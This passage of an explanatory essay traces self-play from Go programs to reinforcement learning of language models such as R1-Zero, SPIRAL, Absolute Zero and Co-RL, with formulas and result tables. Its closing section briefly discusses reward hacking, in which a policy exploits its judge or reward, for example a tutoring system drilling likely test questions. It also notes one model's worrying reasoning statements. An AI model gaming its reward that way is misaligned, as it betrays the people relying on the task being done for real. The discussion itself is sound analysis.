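
Kong and colleagues also found that self-play can produce misleading training data. In Connect Four, the self-play agent won from 14% of the positions that the solver had judged lost for it, because its opponent, a copy of itself, made a mistake. A value network trained on these results learns to rate lost positions too highly. Oracle training didn't solve this problem, since the corresponding figure was 17%.

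### Self-play, the network or the training data

There is some evidence that self-play causes these weaknesses. When both sides share the same blind spot, neither exploits the other's mistake, as the Connect Four results show. Several separately trained Go programs were vulnerable to ring attacks, and the vision transformer, which also learned only from its own games, lost to them too. Tseng and colleagues therefore consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest that methods such as PSRO or the one used for DeepNash might find and remove such weaknesses during training.

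However, networks trained only on human games can have the same problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks solely on a million games by strong amateurs. They then played each one against Wang and colleagues' adversary, 720 times in all, from positions where a ring was already forming. The adversary won 70.4% of games against the convolutional network, but only 23.9% against a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers.

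The two networks learned from the same games, so their design must explain much of the difference. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge whether a group will survive by a local method that fails on large groups. For example, a network might count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, and around a ring it could count the same liberties twice. Wang and colleagues found some support for a specific fault of this kind. Changing one stone to break a ring strongly affected a small part of KataGo's network, and training against the attack changed the same part.

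Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network with added transformer layers, so their result doesn't show that adding these layers makes a network safe. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary but 78% to one trained against it, though the search settings differed.

The best explanation is probably that large, endangered rings are rare in both human games and ordinary self-play. A network can play very well without learning to judge them, and its design affects how badly it fails when they appear. Consistent with this explanation, adding a few ring positions to training stopped the original attack, but the network didn't learn a rule general enough to stop new versions of it. Self-play makes the problem worse because it doesn't steer either player toward positions that both misjudge. To measure how much worse, researchers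 could train the same network design once on human games and once by self-play, then attack each network with new adversaries given the same amount of computation.

### Which tests to run first

1. Play at least 400 games against the exact supervised policy from which training started, with both policies at low temperature. If the agent doesn't win clearly, there is little reason to pay for the other tests yet.

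2. Play programs that had no part in training, preferably ones trained by different methods. Compare the results with what the agent's ratings predict. If it wins much less often than expected, the ratings are inflated.

3. If a smaller version of the game has a solver, train an agent on it with the same method and check its moves, including from random positions. This can reveal mistakes that opponents don't punish, although the full-size agent may have different ones.

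4. Play ranked people under agreed time limits and report the number of games and the confidence interval. This is the direct test of whether the agent has passed the experts. If it wins nearly every game, add handicaps to measure its lead.

5. Freeze the agent and train several adversaries against it from different starting points, first without search and then with the amount of search it will use in play. The successful attacks on KataGo suggest budgeting at least a tenth of the agent's own training computation. If an adversary wins, study its games and see whether a person can copy the strategy. After any fix, train new adversaries, because the old ones can only show that the agent has learned to beat them.

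## Carrying the method over to language models

A large language model can go through the same two stages as AlphaGo's policy. It first learns to imitate people, then improves with a policy gradient on text it generates itself. The model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) given the text so far. Most of the other parts of the method also carry over.

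| In Go | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Position | The question and the answer so far |
| Move | The next token |
| Expert data | Text written by people |
| Imitation learning | Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token |
| Supervised policy | The pretrained model, or base model |
| Complete game | Complete answer |
| Rule for who won | No general equivalent |

A computer can use the rules of Go to determine the winner of any finished game with very little computation, however strange the moves were, but no comparable rules exist for judging whether an essay is good. Researchers have worked around this by training models on questions whose answers a program can check, having models play games with clear rules, and letting models judge their own answers.

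In self-play, the model supplies its own opponent or problems, so training on checkable answers alone isn't self-play. A model trained on a fixed list of maths problems, for example, has no opponent, and the problems don't get harder as it improves.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

The best-known early example is R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek started from a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and skipped the usual step of training it to imitate worked solutions, because the company thought human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The model earned a reward for correct answers, which a program checked by comparing maths answers with known ones and running code against tests. It also earned an equally weighted reward for separating its reasoning from its final answer.

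DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version of PPO that needs no value network. For each question, the model writes a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*G*</sub>. The advantage of answer *i* is

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*G*</sub>))/std(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*G*</sub>),

where std is the standard deviation. Training then maximises PPO's clipped objective with a penalty for leaving a reference model:

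E[(1/*G*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> min(ρ<sub>*i*</sub>*A*<sub>*i*</sub>, clip(ρ<sub>*i*</sub>, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*<sub>*i*</sub>) − β KL(π, π<sub>ref</sub>)].

The baseline is the group's average reward, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Questions therefore need to be about as hard as the model can manage, just as an opponent in a game should be about as strong as the learner.

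Training ran for 10,400 steps. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for about 5.3 million answers in all. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model also came to write much longer answers, in which it checked earlier steps and tried other approaches more often.

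But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Its reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so training did not favour readable reasoning. DeepSeek therefore brought back human examples for its next model, R1. It trained the base model to imitate thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further imitation.

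| Test | R1-Zero | After the first imitation stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

The imitation stage made the model much better at following instructions but worse at maths than R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker maths to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then restored its maths performance. A reward for keeping the reasoning in one language slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. As in Diplomacy, human data were most useful where the result had to suit people.

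Researchers in 2026 have looked for rewards that don't rely on lists of questions with known answers. *PretrainZero* applies reinforcement learning to ordinary Wikipedia text. The model picks out informative passages and reasons about what they contain before predicting them, so the text supplies the answers. The method needs no labelled questions but still depends on human writing.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

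DeepSeek's base model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and written reasoning. Guo and colleagues say that this let it produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. So it's unclear whether reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

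In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training that raises the 1% to 50% improves pass@1 by 49 percentage points but pass@256 by only about 8.

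The next table follows one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The test set held 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
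| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, success on a single attempt nearly tripled, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell by about five points. Most of the later progress was on the training problems, which suggests that the model was partly memorising them.

The trained models solved few problems that their base models couldn't. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems within the allowed attempts, and its base model solved all of those plus four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues also read correct solutions to the hardest problems and found that most of the base model's successes came from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses.

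This is probably because a policy gradient can reinforce only what the policy tries, in language as in games. If a model uses the right approach once in 10,000 answers and writes eight answers per question, the approach will appear for about one question in 1,250. Meanwhile, training reinforces approaches that already succeed fairly often, so they become more common. The effect resembles lowering the sampling temperature, but raising the trained model's temperature restored only part of the lost range.

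AlphaGo Zero could start from random play, but Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has far too many possible answers to explore at random. Pretraining makes sensible answers likely enough to find, but most answers that depart far from this training are nonsense and earn no reward.

Imitation did add abilities when the teacher was stronger. A model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. A Go network would get the same advantage from copying better players.

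The decline at 256 attempts was small and didn't appear everywhere, so it supports only a cautious conclusion. On MATH-500, an easier problem set, all six reinforcement-learning methods in one comparison scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts. The training runs were also short, at 450 steps in the table compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Writing 32 answers per question instead of 8 slightly improved success over many attempts, but the trained model still fell behind its base model.

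The main reply relies on longer training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and reported reasoning strategies that the base model didn't reach even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA, which developed the method, later found that progress with extra steps eventually levelled off, and turned to sampling more answers for each problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, published in June 2026, argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can also extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

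Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability rather than a sharpened existing one. With enough attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in two, "sharpening" is a technically defensible description, but it misses the practical change. The most reasonable reading is that short runs mainly sharpen what a model can already do, while longer and more varied runs can make solutions common that no practical amount of sampling would have found.

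### Games played in words

Self-play gives a language model an opponent that improves as it does. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to play noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card game), and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and REINFORCE adjusts the reasoning and the moves according to who won.

The two sides of a game may have different chances of winning, so each role *p* in each game *G* has its own baseline:

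*b*<sub>*G*,*p*</sub> ← α*b*<sub>*G*,*p*</sub> + (1 − α)*R*<sub>*p*</sub>, and *A* = *R*<sub>*p*</sub> − *b*<sub>*G*,*p*</sub>.

Here *R*<sub>*p*</sub> is the result for that role, and α controls how slowly the average changes. If the first player averages +0.3, a win is worth +0.7 to the first player and +1.3 to the second. Without these baselines, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 steps and left the space for it empty.

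Liu, Yu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks in maths, science and general knowledge. They also trained the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitation, Kuhn poker only | 37.4% |
| Imitation, all three games | 39.7% |
| Self-play, Kuhn poker only | 43.4% |
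| Self-play, all three games | 44.5% |

Self-play worked better than imitating a stronger player, just as TD-Gammon's self-play had worked better than training on Tesauro's recorded games. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount, from 39.5% to 49.6%.

A game with three cards is unlikely to have taught the model much maths, but Liu, Yu and colleagues found habits in the model's play that also help with maths, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. The model had probably learned these habits in pretraining and used them more consistently after self-play. Some of the gain may also have come from giving complete, properly formatted answers, which base models often fail to do. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, improved by only 2 points.

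### Models that set their own problems

A model can also play against itself by setting problems and then trying to solve them, much as Alice set tasks for Bob in asymmetric self-play. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to do both with short Python programs. Each task asks the model to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Running the code gives the correct result, so the model can't benefit from setting a problem with a wrong answer.

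The model earns a reward of 1 for solving a task. Its reward for setting one depends on *s*, the share of its attempts that succeed:

*r*<sub>propose</sub> = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and 0 otherwise.

With eight attempts, a task scores 0.875 if the model solves it once, 0.5 if it solves it four times, and 0 if it always or never solves it. The formula therefore gives the highest scores to tasks that are very hard but still possible.

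The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 1.8 points higher on maths and coding than earlier models trained on human-written questions. Training only on code tasks raised maths scores by 10.9 points for a general base model and 15.2 for one specialised in code. Larger models improved more, gaining 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. A version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying statements in its reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment".

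*R-Zero* gives the two roles, Challenger and Solver, to separate copies of one base model. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* has one agent insert bugs into real software and repair them. *Propose, Solve, Verify* replaces software tests with formal verification, in which a program proves that code meets its specification. This makes the reward more reliable, because faulty code can pass a limited set of tests.

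Questions about the wider world need a source of facts. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a pair of models that can search for information. One writes questions from what it finds, and the other searches for the answers. The solver still learns only from whether its final answer was right, so it gets little information about which of its searches helped.

*π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) gives the solver more detailed feedback. Its examiner writes a question and records the searches that led to it. A teacher model is given this record and predicts each token of the solver's answer, and the solver learns from both those predictions and the final result. The teacher is no larger than the solver, and its parameters are a running average of the solver's. As in AlphaGo Zero, the learner gets a target at every step as well as a result at the end.

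The examiner's reward based on the student's success is (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1) when the student answers *k* of *n* attempts correctly, except that it is zero if *k* is 0 or *n*. The table gives average scores on seven question-answering tests. Search-R1 learned from human-written questions by reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Untrained | Search-R1 | *Dr. Zero* | *π-Play* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
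| Qwen3-4B | 9.8% | 34.2% | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 23.8% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 34.7% | 39.3% | 40.0% |

Both self-play methods matched or beat training on human questions. The teacher mainly sped up learning, by a factor of two to three according to the paper. With the smallest model, one round of *π-Play* beat three rounds of *Dr. Zero*, but with Qwen3-8B, *π-Play* needed two rounds to come close. Gains were small by the third round, and Qwen3-4B got slightly worse. The teacher had to see the record of searches, because one that saw only the correct answer was no better than no teacher.

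These methods need no human questions, but they all start from models pretrained on human text, and the search agents also look things up in Wikipedia.

### Self-play without human text

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removes human text from training as well. Two networks, a generator and a learner, start from random parameters. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and running them produces sequences of bytes. The learner trains to predict each next byte, and a policy gradient adjusts the generator according to how useful its sequences are to the learner.

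Choosing the reward was difficult. Rewarding sequences that the learner predicts badly fails because a program can simply output random bytes, which are impossible to predict and teach nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead compare the change that a sequence would make to the learner with the change that the learner has already gone through:

*r* = |⟨∇*L*(*y*), *P* ⊙ (θ<sub>half</sub> − θ<sub>now</sub>)⟩|.

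*L*(*y*) is the learner's prediction error on sequence *y*, θ<sub>now</sub> is its current parameters, and θ<sub>half</sub> is its parameters from halfway through training so far. *P* scales each parameter by the size of the step the training method would take, ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one, and the angle brackets add up the products. A sequence the learner already predicts well causes almost no change and gets almost no reward. Random bytes cause changes, but they also get little reward because these changes don't line up with what the learner has been learning. The highest rewards go to sequences that are still difficult but build on recent progress.

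The generator discovered recognisable mathematics. Programs for the Fibonacci sequence appeared by round 512, whereas drawing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner also improved steadily at predicting English text, images, speech and music that it had never trained on. Its error followed

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *AC*<sup>−α</sup>,

where *C* is the amount of computation and *E* is the level at which the error would settle. For text, α was 0.123, compared with 0.048 to 0.099 in studies that trained on real text.

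The larger exponent means that the error approaches *E* faster, but *E* is higher for a model that has never seen any English, so self-play doesn't necessarily predict English better. Training on artificial grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images and sound. Cowsik and colleagues used some real text and DNA to choose training settings, but not to train the networks.

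Self-play also helped prepare networks for ordinary pretraining. A network that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens of real audio to finish learning, compared with 496 million for one that started from random parameters. For images, the figures were 421 and 588 million. These savings don't account for the compute used for self-play, which one would have to spread over many later training runs.

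All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works at a useful scale. A generator can discover the Fibonacci sequence by running programs, but it can't learn facts like the capital of France that way. Cowsik and colleagues therefore see the method as a possible addition to human data, not a replacement.

### When a model rewards itself

Many questions have no answer key and no program that can check the answers. One solution is to reward a model for giving consistent answers. TTRL, for example, samples several answers to a question and rewards each one that matches the most common answer. Other methods reward the model's confidence directly.

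Majority voting works well when the model is usually right. If it gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of 11 answers will be wrong about three times out of four, and training will usually reinforce the mistake. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Co-RL* that, in a simplified setting with one right and one wrong answer, training drives a model's accuracy to 0% if it starts below 50% and to 100% if it starts above.

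In practice, the reward can rise to its maximum while accuracy falls, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces this collapse to the parameters that problems share. An update that makes "C" more likely on one question also makes it slightly more likely on others. If the model is still undecided on many of them, their votes shift towards "C" and reinforce the change. This explains why collapse appears only when training uses many problems. In a small network, removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse.

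An entropy bonus can help too, as it did in rock-paper-scissors. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested bonuses of different strengths on a small language model that answered 64 multiple-choice questions with single letters. In one version of the training, a bonus that kept a varied model from collapsing was too weak to rescue one that had already collapsed, so it is safer to use the bonus from the start than to wait for signs of collapse.

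Yang and colleagues proposed another remedy in August 2026. They train two models at once and reward each for matching the other's majority answer. In their simplified setting, with equal learning rates, both models end up right on a question if their initial chances of being right add up to more than 100%. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the rest, and the other has the opposite strengths. Each would end up right on only half the questions if rewarded for matching its own majority answer, but both would end up right on all of them if rewarded for matching each other's.

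The same theorem shows that a partner can make a model worse. If one model is right 60% of the time and the other 30%, both end up wrong, although the first would have reached the right answer alone. Like a vote among chess players, the method fails when the participants make the same mistakes. Models from different families agreed on 68.4% of questions by the end of training, compared with 79.8% for models from the same family. Rewording the questions for one of the models lowered agreement to 60.4% and gave the best results.

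| Model | Before training | TTRL | *Co-RL* with reworded questions | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

These are averages over seven tests of maths, coding and science. Oddly, training on other models' votes worked better than training on true answers, but the gaps are mostly under one point, and the latter didn't have the benefit of reworded questions.

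The main advantage of *Co-RL* is stability. By the end of training, it was about 22 points ahead of TTRL on MATH-500. In the full comparison, the gap on that test was only 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, presumably because the TTRL score came from before its collapse. A developer with a few checkable questions could stop TTRL before it collapses and lose much less accuracy. Neither method can correct a mistake that both models share, because training uses no outside evidence.

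### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make a broader case for self-generated data in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that the supply of high-quality human data is running out, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They propose that future systems learn mostly by acting in the world over long periods, with rewards based on the results of their actions instead of on human judgements of their answers.

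Results in games support applying the method to language models, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed an identical network trained on human games. R1-Zero extended part of this success to mathematics and code. Yue and colleagues have doubts about current training, but they also think that longer interaction with an environment could lead models to strategies that pretraining doesn't contain.

The most serious objection is that the policy may learn to exploit its reward instead of doing the task well. Guo and colleagues warn that this can happen when another model judges the answers, so DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage. Rewards based on real consequences can be exploited too. A tutoring program rewarded for its pupils' test scores could raise them by drilling likely questions. Go avoids this problem because the program is rewarded for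 winning, which is the actual goal.

Learning from real experience is also slow. A Go program can play millions of games against itself in a few days, but a medical treatment or a business decision may take months to show its effect. DeepSeek made little use of reinforcement learning even for software engineering, because each attempt took too long to evaluate, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's earlier model. A fast simulator would help, but someone has to build it, and the model may learn the simulator's errors.

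Another objection is that the successes with language have depended on human data from the start. Without pretraining, R1-Zero would almost never have written a correct solution to reinforce. This is a strong argument against discarding human text, but a weaker one against Silver and Sutton, who mainly ask how systems can improve beyond it. Their argument also suggests a way to supply the facts missing in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, since a system that acts in the world can learn facts that aren't in any human record, while a system that only plays against itself can't.
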